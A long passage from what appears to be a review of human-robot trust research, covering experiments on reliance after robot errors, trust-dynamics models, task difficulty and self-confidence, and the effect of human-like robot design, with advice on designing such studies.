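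Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) found a similar loss of trust in a robot when time was short. Participants navigated a virtual maze in two rounds, choosing each time whether to use a robot as a guide. The robot performed badly in two of the three conditions. Self-reported trust was 53 per cent lower after a poor performance and correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745). An earlier technical report on this research, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), found a significant loss of trust after a single failure.

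That correlation is far above the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance. One reason is that the experiment changed the robot's performance, which raised or lowered trust and reliance together. People also reported their trust in relation to one specific choice, and they may have adjusted their answer to match what they had just done.

Someone who had seen the robot guide fail once, and knew nothing else about it, had good reason to leave it and try another way out. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts. After one failure in one attempt, the estimated chance of success next time is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or a third. The students who ignored an aid after 200 trials had much better evidence in its favour, so theirs is a clearer case of algorithm aversion.

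In other experiments, people cooperated with robots that had plainly malfunctioned. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had 40 people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice into a potted plant. Participants considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result. People have also followed a robot that had already made mistakes in some staged evacuations.

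Several differences between the experiments may explain why people abandoned the machine in some and not in others. The students who ignored a better aid already had their own answers and could reject the aid without extra effort. The plant operators would have had to control a subsystem by hand, and those already working manually would have had to give up a routine. In Salem's experiment, a robot that moved clumsily might still have been passing on its owner's wishes correctly, so its faults were weak evidence about the requests.

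Salem's participants may also have been obeying the experimenter. They knew that researchers had set up the home and the robot, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them do serious damage. This could explain why they rated the faulty robot poorly but still did what it asked. Politeness or curiosity could also explain it, and the experiment cannot distinguish any of these motives from reliance.

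These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A better test would use one faulty robot and vary the conditions around it. Only half the participants could have a workable alternative, and within each half the robot's request could be related or unrelated to its earlier fault. To check for obedience, the evaluator could add a group who believe the session has ended when the robot makes its request. If compliance disappears in that group, compliance in the other groups was probably obedience.

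### Modelling trust over time

Most experiments measure trust once or twice, but operators see a long series of successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this process with two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones:

trust = a/(a + b)

The model treats trust as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, whose average is a/(a + b). Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The starting values of a and b represent what the person believes before meeting the robot.

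Suppose someone starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3.

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| After seven more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| After 20 successes since the failure | 33 | 5 | 0.87 |

One failure more than cancels the gain from five successes, and the robot needs 20 successes to return to its earlier peak. The size of each change follows from the formula:

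rise after a success = (1 − trust) × success weight/(a + b + success weight)

fall after a failure = trust × failure weight/(a + b + failure weight)

When trust is high, a failure changes it more than a success does, even if both have the same weight, because the person already expected success. At the starting values, with both weights equal to 1, a success raises trust by 0.018 and a failure lowers it by 0.073. A larger fall than rise is therefore not enough to show that people give failures extra weight and so punish machines too harshly.

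In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. In the delivery task, average trust was 65.3 out of 100 at the start, 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. The fall was almost twice the rise, but a rough fit of the model to these averages gives a failure weight only about 6 per cent larger than the success weight. The success also came with a "glad" display, which may have added to the rise, so the true difference in weights could be larger.

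Under the formula, each new event also changes trust less as experience accumulates, because a + b keeps growing. With the weights of 1 and 3, a failure at the start would cut trust from 0.80 to 0.62. After 100 successes, the first failure would cut it only from 0.98 to 0.96. For a given amount of experience, however, a failure reduces trust more when trust is higher. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found this pattern among people who watched a robot clear a table.

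If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r × success weight/(r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time and reads that 0.75 as the robot's accuracy would wrongly overrule it. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.90. This makes precise the view that people abandon machines too readily, but it applies only if people's trust ratings work like estimates of accuracy.

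The model also helps explain why questionnaires at the end of a run hid the effect of early failures. It adds up successes and failures regardless of their order. Suppose the person in the example sees 16 successes and four failures. Trust ends at 0.63 whether the failures come first or last, so ratings at the end would be identical. But trust averaged over the 20 tasks is about 0.52 if the failures come first and 0.85 if they come last.

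### How well the models predict

Guo and Yang tested their model of trust on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' detection system was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers predicted each person's trust from the drones' record, the other 38 people's data and some of that person's own reports. For most participants, a failure had a larger estimated weight than a success.

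Given trust reports from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, Guo and Yang's model had a typical prediction error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models did worse, with errors of 0.101 for the time-series model from Lee and Moray's research and 0.139 for Optimo, a model from 2015. But Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the robot's performance, and Optimo was designed to learn from people's behaviour too. They also did not compare their model with the simple assumption that trust had stayed the same since the last report. That assumption might predict trust well, because most participants' trust settled after the early trials.

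The model is less accurate when people report their trust less often. Its error was 0.059 when they reported it every second trial and 0.085 when they reported it every 25th. It also fits some people badly. Guo and Yang identified three types of people: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust follows the robot's record and stabilises; oscillators, whose trust keeps swinging; and disbelievers, whose trust stays low. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, so the robot's successes had hardly any effect on their trust for the model to capture.

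Some of the model's simplifications conflict with the experiments on errors. It gives false alarms and misses the same weight, and it ignores whether a failure led to a bad outcome. An evaluator could address the first problem by keeping one pair of totals for alarms and another for silences. The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, so old failures count as much as recent ones, which makes little sense if engineers have since repaired the robot.

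*TIP* (2023) extends the approach to teams. In its model, a person's trust in a robot depends on both direct experience and what teammates say about it, so someone can gain or lose trust in a robot they have never used. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and can express it as a single number. Either assumption could fail in a real crew. For example, a junior member may hesitate to criticise a robot that the commander likes.

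Williams and colleagues (2025) modeled trust as responding differently to good and bad performance. They calculated the next level of trust from the current level, the robots' recent performance and a constant, using one set of coefficients for performance above expectations and another for performance below them. In their search-and-rescue simulation, performance meant how fast the robots had recently found survivors compared with their record so far. The 51 participants could report a rise or fall in trust at any time, and the simulation paused for a report after 45 seconds without one. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

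They sorted people into three groups by how long their trust persisted in good and bad periods. About 59 per cent were "ambivalent", with trust that persisted about equally in both. Another 33 per cent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8 per cent were "optimistic", the opposite. Separate equations for the groups had smaller worst-case errors than one equation for everyone. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, they also did better than equations fitted to each individual, probably because the individual equations had picked up peculiarities of the first session.

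The groups need testing on more people, because eight per cent of this sample is only about four participants. The published coefficients for the pessimistic group also imply that finding survivors faster than expected slightly lowers trust, which is odd. The equation may predict this group's ratings reasonably well without correctly describing why they change.

The results do not show whether the 2025 model is more accurate than the 2020 one, because Williams and colleagues reported the largest squared errors in each group, Guo and Yang reported an average error across people, and the tasks and trust reports differed. A fair comparison would run both models on the same participants, with the same number of trust reports, and include a baseline that assumes trust doesn't change. It should also test whether either model predicts when people will overrule the robot, since a model can predict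 trust ratings accurately but predict an operator's actions poorly.

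## Testing the effect of task difficulty and self-confidence

When people decide whether to use a machine, they often compare it with doing the work themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) studied this comparison in the same simulated pasteurisation plant they had used in their earlier work on faults. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. In general, they used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and worked by hand otherwise.

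Difficulty can raise reliance without raising trust. Suppose an operator rates their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and their confidence in their own skill at 8. They will probably work by hand. If the task becomes harder and their self-confidence drops to 4, they will probably hand over to the controller, although their trust in it is still 6. An experimenter who recorded only the handover might conclude that trust had risen.

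Operators switch between manual and automatic control at different points, not always when their trust in the automation equals their self-confidence. One operator might hand over control as soon as trust is slightly higher, while another might wait until it is much higher. Lee found that operators' individual biases towards automatic or manual control matched their general attitudes to automation.

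This comparison between trust and self-confidence resembles the rule for warranted reliance when all errors are equally serious, which is to follow the machine only if it is more accurate than the person. If people's trust and self-confidence were both accurate, the comparison would lead them to the right choice. But people who judge a machine correctly can still rely on it too little because they overrate themselves. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues (2000) in which the automation's reliability affected operators' trust but not their self-confidence, so showing people that a machine works well may not correct their overconfidence.

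### When harder tasks increase reliance

In the last of three experiments, Patton varied task difficulty and measured trust and self-confidence separately. The 86 participants steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which other ship was hunting or shadowing theirs. They could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. One group started with two other ships and another with 28, and both then moved to 15.

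In the group that went from two ships to 15, average trust hardly changed (3.20 and 3.21), but self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which accounted for nearly all the change in the difference between the two. Across both groups, people turned the aid on in 45 per cent of choices with two ships and 78 per cent with 15. With 28 ships the figure was 83 per cent, but this rise could have been due to chance. The difference between trust and self-confidence was also about the same with 28 ships as with 15.

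The number of ships predicted use of the aid even after Patton accounted for self-confidence, perhaps because tracking many ships is tiring and the aid saves effort. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, which accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation. In Wiczorek and Meyer's 2019 experiment, where the aid was always on, trust predicted reliance but self-confidence did not.

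A harder task may also leave reliance unchanged. In Patton's first experiment, students matched package codes while dispatching lorries as they filled up. An optional aid signalled when a lorry was ready. Harder codes reduced matching accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent but barely changed students' confidence in dispatching lorries by hand or their use of the aid. This fits Lee and Moray's account, though the students may simply have seen no reason to rely more on a lorry aid when the codes were harder.

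People also misjudge how much help they need. In Patton's second experiment, with 50 people and between five and 20 ships, those who did badly on their own used the aid no more than those who did well (r = .007). Horrey and colleagues (2009), cited by Patton, found that drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving without one, although they drove significantly worse. Schwark and colleagues (2010), however, found that telling people a trial would be difficult made them agree with an automated system more often, whatever the trial's real difficulty.

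Extra work on other tasks has less consistent effects. Of three studies that Patton reviewed, one found that people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and complied more with alarms. Another found no change in trust or reliance, but people looked at the automated task less. In the third, people looked at the automated task less even though they trusted the automation less. Busy people may stop checking a machine because they have no time.

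### Advice from algorithms and from crowds

People may take more advice on hard tasks regardless of who gives it. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested this in three online experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The easiest photograph contained 15 people and the hardest 5,000. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number, so only the label differed.

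The researchers measured how much weight people gave advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs. Harder photographs raised the weight by about 0.13 for the crowd's advice and about 0.17 for the algorithm's. Across all three experiments, the increase was 0.035 to 0.038 larger for the algorithm.

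By these figures, roughly four fifths of the increase in reliance on the algorithm would also have occurred with advice from people, which is another reason to compare a robot adviser with a human one. The smaller increase specific to the algorithm remained after the researchers accounted for people's initial accuracy and confidence, so low self-confidence probably doesn't explain it. People may instead believe that software is particularly good at counting large crowds. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found no such effect of difficulty or found the opposite.

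Relying more on advice for hard photographs helped people in the first two experiments because the advice was always right. In the third, half the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and they penalised the algorithm slightly more than the crowd for it. But the published coefficients suggest that people could discount bad advice only on easy photographs. On those, good advice had about 0.11 more weight than bad advice. Difficulty reduced that advantage by about 0.15, which would leave none on hard photographs.

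People may therefore depend on advice most when they are least able to judge it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly found that people trusted deliberately misleading AI explanations more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

People can also judge a machine by how it performs on an easy task. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked participants to detect targets with an imperfect automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, and it erred either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones.

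In both experiments, participants whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less than those whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Participants seem to have reasoned that an aid that fails at easy tasks must be worse at hard ones.

That inference is usually fair for a person, but different things may be difficult for a machine. Suppose two aids have the same overall accuracy, and people find half of all cases easy and half hard.

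| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Aid A | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Aid B | 95% | 65% | 80% |

If all errors are equally serious, a person with aid A should keep their own answers in easy cases and follow the aid in hard ones, which would make them right 92.5 per cent of the time. The same approach with aid B would give only 80 per cent. Aid A is much more useful because it is accurate in the hard cases that the person often gets wrong, but its errors in easy cases are the kind that damage trust most. Someone who stopped using it after seeing those errors would again be right only 77.5 per cent of the time.

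Part of the effect may come from how many errors people notice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* lists the obviousness of an aid's errors among the factors that influence how much people depend on it. When a target is hard to see, a person may miss it too and never learn that the aid was wrong. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by giving one group feedback after every trial, so they learn of both easy and hard errors.

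Robots run by AI models can make obvious mistakes, such as bringing a toddler a knife, as some did in Anthropic's simulations. A fire crew that saw such a mistake might also reject the robot's warning about a weak floor. That would be underreliance if the robot had a problem only with household objects, but the crew would have good reason to doubt the warning if the robot had misunderstood its surroundings.

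### Random advice about simulated drone strikes

Low self-confidence was associated with heavy reliance on a useless robot in a simulation of decisions to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people direct an armed drone to 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, and each photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the missing symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

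A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants. It had told them that it could process such images, that it could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the trials, regardless of who was right. Participants then identified the target again, gave a second confidence rating, and chose whether to fire a missile. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

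Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

The first experiment tested 135 students. A life-size humanoid robot was physically present for 66 of them and projected for the other 69, which made no difference to how often they followed it. The students' first identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of trials. When the robot agreed, they almost always repeated their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 per cent. They also reversed the decision to fire or withdraw in 61.9 per cent of cases.

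These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers people abandoned. Let a be the share of correct first answers that they reversed and b the share of wrong ones. If first answers were also right 72.1 per cent of the time in the trials with disagreement, then:

all reversals: 0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583

correct final answers: 0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.442a − 0.721 = 0.045, so a is about 53 per cent and b about 72 per cent. For every 100 disagreements, the results would be:

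| | Reversed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| First answer wrong | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Participants could tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, since they gave up the wrong ones more readily (d' is about 0.5). But they switched far too often, so they ended with 54 correct answers instead of the 72 they would have had by ignoring the robot. Because the robot agreed with them in the other half of the trials, accuracy across all 12 trials fell less, to about 63 per cent.

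Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident before the advice than those who reversed it, averaging 66 compared with 49. Those who reversed were no more confident afterwards, averaging 48, so they seem to have followed the robot while still doubting that it was right.

The second experiment tested 423 American adults online, each with one of three virtual robots. The first was the same humanoid. The second, a machine with cameras, spoke and reacted as the humanoid did. The third looked like the second but, after explaining the task, gave its verdicts only as text. Participants' first identifications were right in 65.0 per cent of trials. They reversed 67.3 per cent of the identifications the robot disagreed with, and accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent.

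Appearance and manner had little influence. The reversal rate was 67.9 per cent with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking machine and 65.1 per cent with the text-only one. People's opinion of their own ability compared with the robot's had a clearer influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves reversed more often. The difference between the two ratings is close to trust minus self-confidence, although participants gave the ratings after the task.

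The method for estimating abandoned answers does not work for this experiment. It gives 70 per cent of correct answers reversed and 62 per cent of wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found that participants reversed correct answers less often. The two results are compatible only if first answers were right more than 75 per cent of the time in the trials with disagreement, compared with 65 per cent overall. Chance is unlikely to produce such a difference in about 2,500 trials, so the assumption behind the calculation may be wrong. For the first experiment, the 53 per cent figure hardly changes if the assumed accuracy is a few points higher or lower, but the 72 per cent figure is less certain.

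### What the drone experiments can establish

Participants clearly relied on the robot too much given its real accuracy, but they may not have been unreasonable. They didn't know its advice was random, and they had some reason to expect that a robot introduced as an image-processing partner could process images.

Twelve trials were too few for participants to tell from their disagreements with the robot that it was guessing. In the long run, if two parties' errors are independent and one of them does better than chance, they will disagree half the time only if the other is guessing. But a person who is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about 32 per cent of trials, and would still have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing six or more times in 12. The experiments therefore show how people treat an untested adviser when they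 are unsure, not whether they would keep following one they know to be unreliable.

None of the participants were recruited as drone operators, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. They also used pilot tests to choose images that would leave people moderately confident. Since unsure people reversed more, easier images would probably have produced a lower reversal rate. The 58 and 67 per cent reversal rates partly reflect the difficulty of the images, so they can't be used to estimate how often a trained crew would reverse its decisions.

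A further objection is that nobody was at risk. Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants said in interviews and questionnaires that they had taken the task seriously. Participants were also less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests a reluctance to kill even in a simulation. This behaviour is better evidence than the questionnaires, particularly in the second experiment, where the researchers excluded anyone who did not report taking the task seriously. But people can try hard at a task without being vulnerable to harm, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires that vulnerability.

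The robot's role as a partner may also have created social pressure. The humanoid repeated its disagreement before participants decided whether to fire, and if they changed their decision it might say "Thank you for changing your mind". Holbrook and colleagues argue that people followed the robot because they thought it was competent. Their evidence is that participants who rated it as more intelligent changed their decisions more often. That evidence is weak on its own, because people who had already followed the robot may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

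The text-only machine provides a better test. It did not argue with participants, thank them or react to their choices, but they still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when it disagreed. The other robots' conversation can therefore explain only a few percentage points. Participants may still have deferred to the researchers, who presented every version as an aid. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) also suggests that people often follow advice to be accurate. In its two studies, advice from humans and AI was equally influential as a source of information, while the evidence that people conformed for social reasons was mixed.

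### Varying difficulty and recording confidence

An evaluator should vary the task's difficulty while keeping the machine's accuracy constant, and calculate the warranted reversal rate at each level. In this illustration, all errors are equally serious and people have no other way to tell who is right.

| Difficulty | Person alone | Robot | Warranted reversal rate | Observed reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
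| Easy | 90% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Medium | 75% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Hard | 60% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

These people overrely on the robot in easy cases and underrely on it in the others, so the rise in the observed rate with difficulty does not mean that overreliance is growing. A real robot's accuracy may also fall as the task gets harder. In Patton's second experiment, the aid highlighted the hostile ship in 89 per cent of trials with five ships but only 62 per cent with 20. After measuring how people respond to difficulty alone, an evaluator should run a second test using the robot's true accuracy at each level of difficulty.

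The difficulty levels need to be far enough apart for participants to feel the difference. Researchers can measure unaided accuracy at each level in a pilot test, and should check in the main experiment that self-confidence also fell as difficulty rose. If it didn't, as with Patton's lorries, a finding that difficulty had no effect on reliance is weak evidence of how people would behave in a task they found overwhelming.

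Participants should rate their confidence before they see any advice, because the advice changes it. In Holbrook's first experiment, confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed and fell by about nine when people kept their answer despite its disagreement. A rating taken only at the end would have mixed people's initial confidence with their reaction to the robot.

It helps to ask participants to state their confidence as a probability of being right. With two equally likely options, the scale runs from 50 per cent for a guess to 100 per cent for certainty. The evaluator can then check whether answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. With Holbrook's scale, which runs from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, the evaluator can tell who was less sure but not who was overconfident.

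*Adapting to the algorithm* (2022) describes a task that suits this approach. Participants judged which way a set of dots was moving and, if unsure, could consult an algorithm they knew was right 70 per cent of the time. If their confidence were accurate and their errors independent of the algorithm's, they should follow its answer whenever they thought their own chance of being right was below 70 per cent. An evaluator could then identify overreliance and underreliance on each trial, using only what the participant knew.

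Trust also needs measuring at each level of difficulty, on the same scale as self-confidence. Subtracting one rating from the other makes the result noisier. If the two ratings vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability of the two ratings − their correlation)/(1 − their correlation)

If each rating has a reliability of .85 and the two correlate at .50, the difference between them has a reliability of .70. Patton tried to avoid this lower reliability by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use of the aid less well (r = .24) than the difference between the ratings did (r = .32). Analysing each rating separately, in addition to the difference, shows which one changed.

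The order of the trials can also affect reliance. In Patton's first experiment, students who did the task by hand before trying it with automation later chose the automation more often than students who started with it. Their trust and self-confidence did not explain the difference. Evaluators should therefore balance the order across participants, or use the order in which real operators will learn the job.

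## Testing the effect of human-like appearance and behaviour

Designers often give robots faces, voices and names to make people more willing to trust them. A face doesn't make a robot more accurate, so if it increases people's reliance on the robot, they may rely on it too much. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot's appearance made little difference to how often people followed its random advice, and its physical presence made none. Other researchers have found larger effects, some in opposite directions.

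"Human-like" can refer to several things. A robot has a human-like shape if it has, for example, a head and arms, even if it is motionless and expresses nothing. It is expressive if it conveys something through its voice, face or gestures. It is responsive if its behaviour depends on what the user does or seems to feel, so a robot dog that follows its user around is responsive even though it doesn't look human. Embodiment is a separate matter, since people can meet the same robot in a room or on a screen.

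### Changing one feature at a time

To test the effect of a human-like feature, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the robot's words, advice and errors the same, but other things tend to change with it.

| Feature | What to vary | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like shape | The robot's body | How capable it looks |
| Expressive voice and face | Gestures, gaze and tone | How much information people get, for example from pointing |
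| Responsive behaviour | Whether it reacts to the user | How much help it gives, and how good the help is |
| Physical presence | In the room or on live video | Its apparent size, and how easily people can read its gestures |

Apparent ability is the most troublesome of these. Suppose people follow a humanoid in 70 per cent of disagreements and a box on wheels in 55 per cent, although both are equally accurate. They may have assumed that the more elaborate machine was better. An experimenter can check by telling a second group of participants how accurate both robots are. If the gap disappears, people were judging ability by appearance, and publishing the robot's accuracy may be enough to correct them. If the gap remains, they are probably responding to the robot socially, and accuracy figures will help less.

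Another way to keep ability constant is to use one robot and change only its description. Onnasch and Roesler (2019) did this in two experiments with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Before working with it, participants read either a human-like or a functional description. They could later donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning. Unexpectedly, the human-like description had a negative effect in the first experiment. However, donations show concern for a robot, which doesn't necessarily mean willingness to take its advice.

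Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of physical presence in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*. Participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases, but when it was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw books in the bin.

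The researchers treated compliance with the request as a test of trust, but people may have complied because refusing is more awkward when the robot is a few feet away. Awkwardness may also explain why Salem's participants poured orange juice into a plant for a robot they considered faulty. A robot's physical presence may therefore affect whether people comply with its requests more than it affects whether they believe its advice. That would fit the result from Holbrook and colleagues, whose robot gave a judgment that people could check against their own memory.

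### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested a machine with no human shape. They divided 100 people among three versions of a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features and suggested when to use them. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris, presented as female and given a recorded human voice that delivered almost the same script as the experimenter.

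Participants drove for about six minutes and then rated the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them.

On a combined measure of trust, people with Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher than those with the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.48). But the two groups' ratings of how much they trusted their car differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, going by the published statistics, and chance could explain that gap. The difference was clear in what Waytz and colleagues call behavioural trust (d = 0.68), which combined the rise in people's heart rate after the crash with how startled they looked to students who watched the videos.

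Neither sign of calm is a measure of reliance, since a driver may stay calm because they trust the car or because they find the voice soothing. The two signs were also only weakly correlated (r = .28), and the measure did not include how long people left the car in control.

Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris more because they attributed a mind to it. They measured this by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are also judgments of how well a car drives, so their explanation is hard to distinguish from a simpler one, that a car seems more competent when it describes what it is about to do than when an experimenter does the talking.

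People also blamed Iris less than the unnamed car for the crash (d = 0.44). The other driver was plainly at fault, so the result does not show how people would have reacted to a mistake by Iris.

### Liking, rated trust and behaviour

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect overall. People liked human-like robots more and said they trusted them more, but they did not feel safer or more empathetic, or perform better. The benefits were most consistent for social robots, such as companions. For other robots, they depended heavily on the setting.

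Performance is the closest of these outcomes to behaviour, but a null result for performance doesn't rule out an effect on reliance. If a robot's advice is about as good as people's own judgment, they could follow it far more often and still perform no better. The meta-analysis is therefore much stronger evidence about what people feel and say than about whether they would follow a human-looking robot in a fire evacuation.

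People don't always find more human-like robots more pleasant. Artificial figures that look nearly but not quite human can cause unease, an effect known as the uncanny valley. A meta-analysis of 72 studies by MacDorman and co-authors found a large effect (1.01 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval 0.80 to 1.22). It measured emotional reactions, so it doesn't show how many people would reject good advice from such a figure. Still, an evaluator who compared only a box on wheels with a cartoonish humanoid would have no grounds for predicting reactions to a lifelike android.

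### Whether trust in human-like machines survives errors

Most of these experiments used machines that worked reliably, but *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) also varied reliability. Participants looked for patterns in sequences of numbers, with advice from an agent presented as a computer, an avatar or a human. When the advice became unreliable, trust in the more human-like agents fell less, especially when participants were more uncertain. The researchers call this trust resilience.

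Resilient trust helps only when errors are rare enough that people should keep following the machine. In this case the computer's advice had become worse, so someone whose trust hardly changed was less well calibrated than someone who lost trust in it.

It is also easy to confuse the size of a fall in trust with the level at which trust ends up. Take these invented reliance rates:

| | Before an error | After an error | Fall |
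|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Human-like robot | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

People's reliance on the human-like robot falls more after the error than their reliance on the plain one, but it remains higher. Researchers could correctly report either that human-likeness makes reliance fall more after an error or that it leaves people more willing to follow a robot that has failed. Experiments therefore need to report reliance before and after the error, not only the change.

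### The expressive robot that interrupted people

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2026, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues tested expressiveness and errors together. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" as it listened. For the others, it followed the same script but stayed motionless. Both groups saw the same robot body, so the comparison tests the effect of expressiveness but not of shape.

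Each man had three interactions with Pepper. He and Pepper began with four minutes of small talk about topics such as travel, food or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, after which Pepper argued for one he had rejected. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and had a chance to change his ranking. In the first two interactions, Pepper's remarks were relevant and its arguments made sense. In the third, it interrupted him, went off topic, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

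The researchers measured trust with questionnaires after each interaction and used video to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. A forehead sensor tracked blood oxygen in the brain using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which lets people talk and move normally. The sensor reaches only the front of the brain, where the researchers focused on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what others intend.

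Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half once it began making errors, and rated trust dropped sharply for both the expressive and the motionless version. Expressiveness had its clearest effects on the brain. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in both prefrontal areas and became more closely coordinated between them. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence on decisions. This chain appeared only with the expressive robot. The researchers suggest that people took its errors as a breach of manners and the motionless robot's errors as a technical fault, and that oxytocin in this setting reflects wariness.

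Accounts of the study differ on whether people lost more trust when the robot was expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, an article by members of the research team (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. The paper's abstract concludes that expressive design "can make robot errors disproportionately damaging to trust", but the amplification it describes is in brain activity and its links with hormones. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they reduce it more when a robot is expressive.

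The fall in influence was also partly reasonable, because a person should be less persuaded by illogical arguments, whoever makes them. Since no ranking of paintings is correct, the experiment can't show whether the men relied on Pepper too much at first or too little afterwards.

The errors always came in the third interaction, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the change. Topoglu and colleagues also report validation analyses with the order balanced, which gave slight support for the hormone pattern, in the same direction.

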